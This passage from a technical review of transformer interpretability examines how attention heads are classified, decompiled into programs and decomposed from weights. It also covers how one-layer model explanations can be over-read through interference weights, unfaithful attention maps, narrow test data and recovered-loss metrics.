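Hayes and colleagues then replaced the real attention weights with the programs' weights while the models ran, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the smallest average increase in perplexity they report is 16%, which means the model gives the correct token about 14% less probability, on a geometric average.

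They compared this with giving heads programs from the wrong category and with deleting the heads. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by over 1,000% once 5 to 10% of heads were replaced. Deletion is a harder test, because a head that brings in the wrong information can do more damage than a missing head. The programs did better than deletion at every level in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues think this is because the best-fitted heads mostly attend to the first token and contribute little. A program can imitate such a head almost perfectly without explaining anything important to the model's performance.

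The question-answering results have the same problem. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing up to 30 to 40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads. But deleting heads gave nearly the same accuracy as replacing them until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. For those heads, benchmark accuracy can't be used to distinguish replacement with a good description from deletion. Each accuracy also comes from only 200 questions, so its standard error is up to 3.5 percentage points.

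The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that the programs capture something useful about which tokens heads attend to. They don't show what the heads do with the information from those tokens, because the replaced heads kept their own value and output weights. The programs also leave a substantial fraction of heads undescribed, since those heads score below 60%.

### Few heads do only one thing

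The overlap score gives full credit for attention that rests on the first token. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, set such attention aside and classified the rest. The study covers all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to "sinks", which here include the BOS marker, the first 64 positions, newlines and any other token that attracts an unusually large share. This definition is broad, so some of the 60% may do useful work. The remaining attention divides as follows:

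| Where the attention goes | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 64 tokens back | 37.2% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation further back | 17.3% |
| Induction targets (what followed an earlier match) | 3.4% |
| An earlier copy of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, brackets and quotation marks | 5.8% |

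In Mistral-7B, 214 heads attend most to the previous token, but the typical head spreads its attention widely. Oskin used twelve categories, slightly finer than the rows above, and in the median head the largest category held only 23% of the attention that didn't go to sinks. Just one head came close to having a single function. That count depends on how fine the categories are. Merging the ones for nearby tokens yields 191 heads that are almost purely local.

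These findings are compatible with the high overlap scores. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and scatters the rest unpredictably. A program that always attends to the first token would score 67% on that head, but it would miss the other 20% of the attention, which may be the part that carries out the head's function.

Lists of labelled heads also vary with the scoring method. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) revises the labels from the original study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The revised list includes all three of the original previous-token heads but only two of the four induction heads.

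### Turning weights into a program

A program can imitate a head's attention without following the same steps as the model. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead derives programs from the weights of small models that each learned one task. The programming language has two main operations. "Select" scores each source by comparing a variable there with a variable at the destination, as a QK circuit does. "Aggregate" applies softmax to the scores and uses the results as weights to average a variable over the sources. The variables start out as lists with one entry per possible token or position, so they remain readable. Feed-forward layers become functions that act on one position at a time.

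This translation is exact for GPT-2-style models if a fixed linear map can stand in for layer normalisation. But it gives every route through the model its own variable, so the programs become enormous. Two models with four heads per layer were trained to find the most frequent character in a string. The one-layer model became a program of 56 lines, and the four-layer model became one of 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then removed every part that made little difference to the output and replaced the remaining matrices with simple rules where possible. This shortened both programs to three lines that describe a copying head with uniform attention, which averages all the characters with equal weight and uses the result as the logits.

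For a model that copies a string with no repeated symbols, the program is the two-layer induction mechanism from the previous section. One select-and-aggregate step stores the preceding token at each position, and a second retrieves the token whose stored predecessor equals the current token. If the string is D A C B and the model has already copied "D A" after a separator, it writes C next because C's stored predecessor is A. Special rules for the separator and the end marker start and end the copying. The method recovered this program without anyone specifying the mechanism in advance.

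Other programs contain less familiar rules. A model that sorts numbers attends most strongly to the smallest number larger than the current one. A model that checks brackets nested at most four deep attends equally to everything, which yields the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and BOS. Shares alone don't show how many brackets are open, but BOS occurs once, so its share equals that of a single token. The model allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the share of BOS.

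Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it matched all of the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The models were trained on strings of up to about 50 symbols, and the programs succeeded mainly for models that remained accurate on strings of up to 150.

| Type of task | Accurate on longer strings | Of these, decompiled | Not accurate on longer strings | Of these, decompiled |
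|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some failures came from the method. It produced readable programs from the models for brackets nested at most two, four or twelve deep, but not from the model for a depth of three, because no linear map could replace that model's layer normalisation. Huang and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as evidence that models handle longer inputs when they have learned a simple program. Part of the pattern may come from the test, which includes strings of up to 150 symbols. Models that can't handle longer inputs make mistakes on these strings, and a short program is unlikely to reproduce those mistakes. The researchers don't claim that the method works for language models. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

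### One function over several heads

Imitation and classification, the two approaches to language models above, both treat the head as the natural unit. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn and colleagues tested this assumption on an 18-layer language model. They trained substitutes for an attention layer, built from 100,000 features that could each combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

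A restricted substitute would probably do somewhat worse whatever the model was like, so the number alone isn't decisive. But the restricted features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Another experiment suggested that functions also extend across layers, because describing layers 4 and 10 together took about half as many active features as describing them separately. Jermyn and colleagues present these results as preliminary. Induction fit a description in terms of individual heads better than one might expect, because the features that performed it relied mainly on the known induction heads.

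Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided up the weights themselves, in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, trained so that only a few matter for any given token. A piece can span all the heads in a layer. The score that head $h$ gives to source $j$ from destination $i$ is then a sum over pairs of pieces:

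$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} q_c(i)\; G^h_{cc'}(i-j)\; k_{c'}(j)$$

Here $q_c(i)$ measures how strongly the destination activates query piece $c$, and $k_{c'}(j)$ measures how strongly the source activates key piece $c'$. The factor $G$ comes from the weights, and it depends on the distance between source and destination because the model uses rotary embeddings.

In the second layer, one query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens and one key piece on 99.8%. Because both are nearly always active, their term depends mainly on distance and is largest for recent tokens. This is the positional template, but it appears in several heads. Removing the term destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had a substantial amount of it. The heads also seem to read different information from those tokens, so together they may carry more than one head could, though Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence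 for this weak.

The same query piece also pairs with a different key piece, which matters on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets, newlines and common words such as "the" and "and". This pair draws most heads towards recent phrase boundaries, with different heads covering different distances. So the layer's clearest previous-token head, which gives the previous token about 60% of its attention, also helps find phrase boundaries. The two functions are easier to separate by pairs of pieces than by heads.

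The decomposition is still a rough approximation. The original model has a loss of 2.71, while running it with only the pieces that the method marks as important gives a loss between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had about that loss after 8 to 12% of its training. The pieces marked as unimportant aren't always safe to remove. When the researchers searched for the most harmful combination to remove, a short search found one that did moderate damage, and a longer search found one that left the model's predictions with little relation to the original's.

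### Recognising head types from weights alone

If templates leave clear traces in the weights, a reader should be able to identify heads without running the model. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to do this for three small character-level language models trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters and English. Each model had four layers of six heads. Kundu removed the embeddings and the output map, so nothing linked the weights to particular characters. Claude could do calculations on the weights but could not run any part of the network.

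Kundu established the right answers by running the full models on repeated random characters. In each model, exactly one head scored above the chosen threshold for induction (Kundu also calls such heads "copying heads"). Claude named that head in all 15 runs, five per model. It named no others for the Japanese model, but for the other two it usually added two or three heads that showed little induction.

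All three induction heads were in the last layer, so knowing that such heads tend to form late would have helped Claude find them. But in every run, the heads Claude named had higher induction scores than all the heads it left out. Someone who knew only the layer and randomly drew sets of heads from it, of the same sizes as Claude's most common answers, would pick the top-scoring heads in all three models about once in 1,800 attempts. This suggests Claude was reading the weights and not just guessing from position. In every run it multiplied out the QK and OV matrices and checked which heads read the output of which others, although the prompt hadn't suggested this method. Kundu tested untrained networks in other parts of the study but not here, so the result doesn't show whether Claude would also report induction heads where none exist.

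Claude always missed the strongest previous-token head in the Python model, which was in the third layer, because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first. It also answered "English" every time when asked what language the model had trained on. Kundu's study replicates earlier work in which GPT-6 Astra named exactly the right induction heads in all three models and also identified the languages. The two studies used different networks, so we can't use their results to rank Claude against GPT-6 Astra.

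### What depth changes

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) sorts heads in pretrained models into six classes, according to whether they attend to the previous token, the current token, the first token, nearby tokens, an earlier copy of the current token, or the token after that copy. A head in a one-layer model could do any of these except the last, which is induction. Copying also occurs in larger models, since an induction head needs an OV circuit that copies.

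The simple reading of the weights doesn't carry over to larger models. In an attention-only model whose first layer has 12 heads, a head in the second layer receives a sum of 13 vectors at each position, one from the token's embedding and one from each earlier head. Its attention score therefore expands into 13 × 13, or 169, terms, and only one of them is the token-by-token table used to read skip-trigrams. Feed-forward layers and further attention layers add many more terms.

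Still, some of these links between heads can be traced. Oskin examined 248 later heads in Mistral-7B. For 167 of them, the earlier head that most influenced their keys was in the first two layers. Those earlier heads gave the previous token 49% of their attention, compared with 1.8% for heads in general. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes the same order in a 192-head model, with previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and all five induction heads in layer 12.

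*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) traces one such link inside GPT-2 small, from a previous-token head in the fifth layer to an induction head in the sixth. The induction head's attention depended mainly on two components, one responding to names and the other to tokens that follow a name. Editing them removed the induction pattern entirely. A first-layer head could detect a name from its token, but detecting that a token follows a name requires information from an earlier head.

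With more layers, heads can also use context to select among several matches. Oskin identified a group of heads in the middle and later layers of Mistral-7B that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. A rule that predicts whatever followed the selected occurrence matches the model's prediction about half the time when it applies. In roughly a tenth of those cases, the heads selected a useful occurrence where a search for the longest matching phrase would have failed, and the words just before that occurrence usually differed from those just before the current token. In one novel, the model continued "to pay the" with "coach", drawing on "to tell the coach" earlier in the same scene, although many other instances of "the" were equally good token matches.

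## How are one-layer models over-read, and what checks catch it?

Anyone with the weights can compute a one-layer model's QK and OV tables exactly, but interpreting them takes judgement. Readers go wrong when they trust the largest entries, mistake an attention map for the computation, assume the model learned the solution they would have written, or test an explanation on too few kinds of text.

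### Large weights that serve no purpose

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies connections that a network has only because it is short of space. When two layers hold features in superposition, the weights between them overlap, so a connection the model needs also creates unwanted ones, called interference weights. An OV table connects 50,000 tokens through 64 dimensions, so it should contain many interference weights.

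A small example is a model that copies five inputs to five outputs through two dimensions. In one setting, Olah and colleagues' trained models arranged features in pentagons, like the five evenly spaced arrows in the previous toy model of merged heads. Each output then gets a weight of 1 from its own input and weights of 0.31 and −0.81 from the others, though the task needs only the 1s. When one input is active at a time, the model can remove the unwanted contributions by subtracting 0.31 from every output and setting negative results to zero. But the −0.81 is still in the weight table, where it looks like a strong link between unrelated features.

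In that example the real weights are still the largest. For a harder case, Olah and colleagues trained a model to imitate a sparse set of connections between 128 inputs and 128 outputs through only 16 dimensions. Of the 16,384 possible connections, about 200 should be nonzero. After training, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff separated them. Anthropic's researchers had seen the same overlap in a one-layer language model with a feed-forward layer. It appeared in the weights linking a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) to the next token.

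The researchers test a weight by removing it, and count it as real if the loss rises by more than 0.0001. Testing every weight this way is slow, since ten million features would have 100 trillion weights between them, so they also tried measures that take less compute, such as how often the two features a weight connects are both active. Training a second model from a different random start also helps. In their simplest model, the real weights were positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. They ask readers to hold all these claims with low confidence.

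In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the harder model, though they had to keep its input weights fixed to get the same behaviour. They trained a ranking of the weights so that keeping only the top-ranked ones would give a low loss, however many were kept. This ranking found the real connections much better than ranking the weights by size did.

They also object that removing weights one at a time misses joint effects. Suppose one head raises "bay" by 4.5 after "keep in" and another lowers it by 4.5. Removing either entry alone changes the prediction a lot, but removing both changes nothing. Arora and colleagues therefore removed all the low-ranked weights together. At its best, the partial model had a lower loss than the complete one, which would make sense if some of the removed weights were making its predictions worse.

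*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference isn't always harmful, because overlap between features that tend to occur together can reinforce the right answer. The table in which attending to *he* also raises the logit of *his* may be an example. A summary of the whole table also doesn't show which entries matter, since a head can have a perfect eigenvalue score even when attending to some tokens lowers their own logits.

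Bushnaq and colleagues took another approach, splitting the weights into simpler pieces. But the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that nobody has tested whether such methods separate interference from intended connections in a model where the interference is known.

Researchers can also train models with fewer nonzero weights to misread. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) keeps the vast majority of weights at zero, which produces smaller circuits for each task. It checks that replacing everything outside a circuit with its average value preserves performance on the task, and that deleting the circuit destroys that performance. The sparse models are less capable than ordinary models with the same total number of weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies what each weight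 in such models does without choosing a behaviour first, so it can also cover weights that belong to no known circuit.

### Different attention, same answer

Early transformer researchers often treated attention maps as explanations because the patterns were easy to see and seemed to follow grammar. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how critics undermined this assumption. Researchers then began to distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which match what the model computes.

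In a text with several types of bracket, the next closing bracket must match the most recent one still open, so the obvious way to predict it is to attend to that bracket. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) trained two-layer models with one head per layer on this task, and they reached at least 97% accuracy. But their second-layer attention usually didn't follow this method, and it varied greatly with the random initialization. The attention patterns of trained models differed by 2.20 to 2.27 on average, on a measure that is 0 for identical patterns and averages 2.85 for random ones.

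An example with invented numbers shows how very different patterns can give the same answer. Suppose the first layer has computed each bracket's nesting depth. In the second layer, an opening bracket at depth $d$ adds $2^d$ to the logit of the closing bracket of its type, and its matching closing bracket subtracts the same amount. The text so far is `( [ ] {`.

| | `)` | `]` | `}` |
|---|---|---|---|
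| Effect of `(` at depth 1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of `[` at depth 2 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Effect of `]` at depth 2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Effect of `{` at depth 2 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| **Total with 25% of attention on each** | **0.5** | **0** | **1** |
| **Total with all attention on `{`** | **0** | **0** | **4** |

Both heads predict `}`. Uniform attention works here because closed pairs cancel and the deepest open bracket outweighs the others combined. The theory in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* also predicts that uniform attention is enough, and models with uniform attention exceeded 99% accuracy in its experiments. Restricting what the first layer could do reduced the difference between trained models to 0.24. Much of the variation therefore came from freedom elsewhere in the model, which the second layer's attention map doesn't show.

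The obvious pattern does sometimes appear. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained similar models on 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep, and found that the second layer did attend to the most recent open bracket. They then gave all the attention to whichever source scored highest. This hardly changed the predictions at the depths used in training, but on deeper nesting the altered model did slightly better than the original. The original had often attended most to the right bracket but given too much attention to others. Changing the attention and comparing the predictions revealed this error, which a map marking only each token's main source would miss.

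### The solution a model could have learned

MAJORITY is the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. In 2022, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved that a one-layer transformer can do this by constructing one. Their transformer attends equally to every token, averages the tokens' values and checks whether the result exceeds one half. Readers might naturally expect a trained model to work the same way.

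In *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY*, Elimadi (2026) trained one-layer, single-head models in which each token's embedding is a single number. Two scores then fully describe the attention, one between identical tokens and one between different tokens. In the hand-built model, the two scores are equal. In all ten runs with softmax, they ended up near 0.55 and −0.55, a gap of about 1.10, so each token attended about three times as much to an identical token as to a different one. These models learned from strings of length 11 and made no mistakes at length 301.

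Elimadi calls the learned solution categorically different from the proof's, but the two are closer than that suggests. After attention, these models average the results over all positions. Give each 1 a value of +1 and each 0 a value of −1. If every token attends equally to everything, each position outputs the lead, meaning the number of ones minus the number of zeros, divided by the length. If every token attends only to its equals, the ones output +1 and the zeros −1, and the average is again the lead. In between, when an equal token gets $r$ times as much attention as a different one and the vote is close, the output is approximately

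$$\text{lead} \times (1 + a - a^2), \qquad a = \frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

The factor in brackets is 1 at both extremes and reaches its maximum of 1.25 at $r = 3$. That ratio corresponds to a gap of $\ln 3$, or 1.099, which is almost exactly what the models learned. The study doesn't include this calculation or explain the size of the gap, but the calculation suggests that training found the attention pattern that makes close votes easiest to decide. This couldn't have been predicted from the proof, which shows only that a solution exists.

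The study also trained models with the idealised attention used in the proof, which attends only to the sources tied for the highest score. With 1,000 training strings of odd length, five of the ten runs succeeded. One of them had a gap of only 0.09, and Elimadi describes it as the only run to approach the hand-built solution. But under this kind of attention any positive gap, however small, makes tokens attend only to their equals, so that run's attention was far from the proof's even though its weights were close.

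The same experiments show how easily a failure caused by the training data can be misread as a limit of the architecture. Accuracy on strings of length 100 was 95.5% after training on odd-length strings but 70.9% after training on even-length strings. The gap came from ties. About 22% of the even-length training strings had as many ones as zeros, and all of these were labelled as having no majority of ones. Training on even-length strings without ties gave 95.8%.

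On other tasks, the alternatives really are different algorithms. Small networks can learn addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2, by treating numbers as angles and adding them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that some networks use this method and others use a qualitatively different one. Networks switched sharply between the two as the researchers varied their width and the strength of their attention. Both methods can also occur in the same network, according to the review of that work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

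Researchers can distinguish between candidate mechanisms by testing the model on inputs for which those mechanisms would produce different outputs. For example, changing the block length separates induction from copying from a fixed distance. This only helps with mechanisms someone has thought of, and Anthropic's researchers didn't at first think of the one in which one head predicts and another cancels.

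### Rules that hold only on the texts tested

In the four-string language, T follows ACQ and F follows BCQ. Someone who tested the two-head model only on strings beginning with A would find the skip-trigram "C ... Q, T" right every time and miss that it is wrong on every string beginning with B.

Shlegeris takes examples like this as a reason to doubt that anyone can understand a model's weights without knowing what text it is given. If B never occurred in the four-string language, its entries would make no difference. He argues that even a model that behaves exactly like a set of skip-trigrams can't be understood from its weights alone, because the weights don't show which tokens occur together. He thinks researchers should accept this dependence on the data and work with it.

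Olah agrees that researchers should use data, much as a programmer reverse-engineering a program would want to watch it run. He also grants that researchers need to know the texts to tell that "keep in mind" is intended and "keep in bay" is a bug. But he most wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike their training data, and an explanation fitted to a narrow set of texts may fail on such inputs.

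His example is an investigation he abandoned in Anthropic's early days. He studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and he quickly found patterns. When he returned to the full range of training texts, his explanation no longer held, because the components he had credited with arithmetic also did other things, often as their main role. He describes the work as very casual, so the evidence is informative but anecdotal. For a narrow task, he might even prefer to train a toy model on it, since a language model's other circuits could overlap with the one under study.

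Friedman and colleagues measured this kind of failure in their bracket models. They compressed the second layer's queries and keys to as few as four dimensions, chosen using 1,000 training texts. On familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly all of the compressed model's predictions matched the original's. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the compressed model often disagreed with it.

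A similar gap appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. On repeated words that one of these models predicted correctly, a version with a single apparent induction head compressed made the same prediction 75% of the time in Java but as little as 61% in other programming languages. Judging the original models by these simplifications would underestimate how well they handled new material.

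These results support Olah's warning about narrow tests, but they don't show that weights can be understood without data. Some attempts to remove interference also rely on data. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that one of the low-compute measures in Olah, Turner and Conerly's study gives more weight to connections between features that are often active together, so its results depend on which texts the counts come from. Olah suggests that a complete account of the mechanism should let someone add facts about a particular set of texts and work out what happens on them.

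Averaging a test's results can hide exceptions, even if the test covers every possible input. In the models that Gross and colleagues trained to output the largest of four numbers, every number from about 7 upwards raised its own logit more than any other logit, but some smaller numbers didn't. These exceptions can matter only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000.

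### What a recovered loss hides

A common test of a template is to put it in the head's place and see how much of the head's contribution to performance survives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-layer model has a loss of 3.20. Removing one head raises the loss to 3.60, and using the template instead gives 3.30. The template then recovers

$$\frac{3.60 - 3.30}{3.60 - 3.20} = 75\%$$

of the head's effect. *causal scrubbing*, a document from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a more general version of the test. It replaces a model's internal values with others that the explanation treats as interchangeable. If the explanation accounts for the behaviour on a set of texts, performance on them shouldn't change.

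The 75% figure depends on how the head is removed. Setting its output to zero may disturb the model more than replacing that output with its average. If a less disruptive removal raised the loss only to 3.40, the same template would recover 50%. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, argue that a component's replacement should carry no information about the input, and that the comparison should be with the best the model could have done without the component. This makes a high percentage harder to reach.

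A poor baseline can make the percentage almost meaningless. When causal scrubbing was applied to a model that checks whether brackets balance, one explanation recovered 72% of the loss relative to a baseline with shuffled answers. Its loss was 1.22, but ignoring the input and always predicting a 26% chance of balance, the actual frequency, would have given a lower loss of 0.57. The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful, because the model's predictions were very confident and their method preserved that confidence even when it produced wrong answers.

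Averaging over texts can hide a template that doesn't resemble the head at all. Suppose the texts in the invented example fall into two equal groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Head removed | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Template in its place | 2.90 | 3.70 | 3.30 |

The template still recovers 75% on average. But in group 1, the model with the template predicts better than the original model, and in group 2, it predicts worse than the model with the head removed. Comparing the predictions of the original and template models text by text would reveal this.

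Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove the template right, since two different rules can give the same output on every text tested. A high score also doesn't show that the head matters much, so Hayes and colleagues compared the effect of their programs with the effect of deleting the heads.

The worst-case proofs by Gross and colleagues are a much harsher test. The main pattern in their models' QK tables was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, but a proof that only roughly bounded the rest of the table guaranteed just 67.5% accuracy on average.
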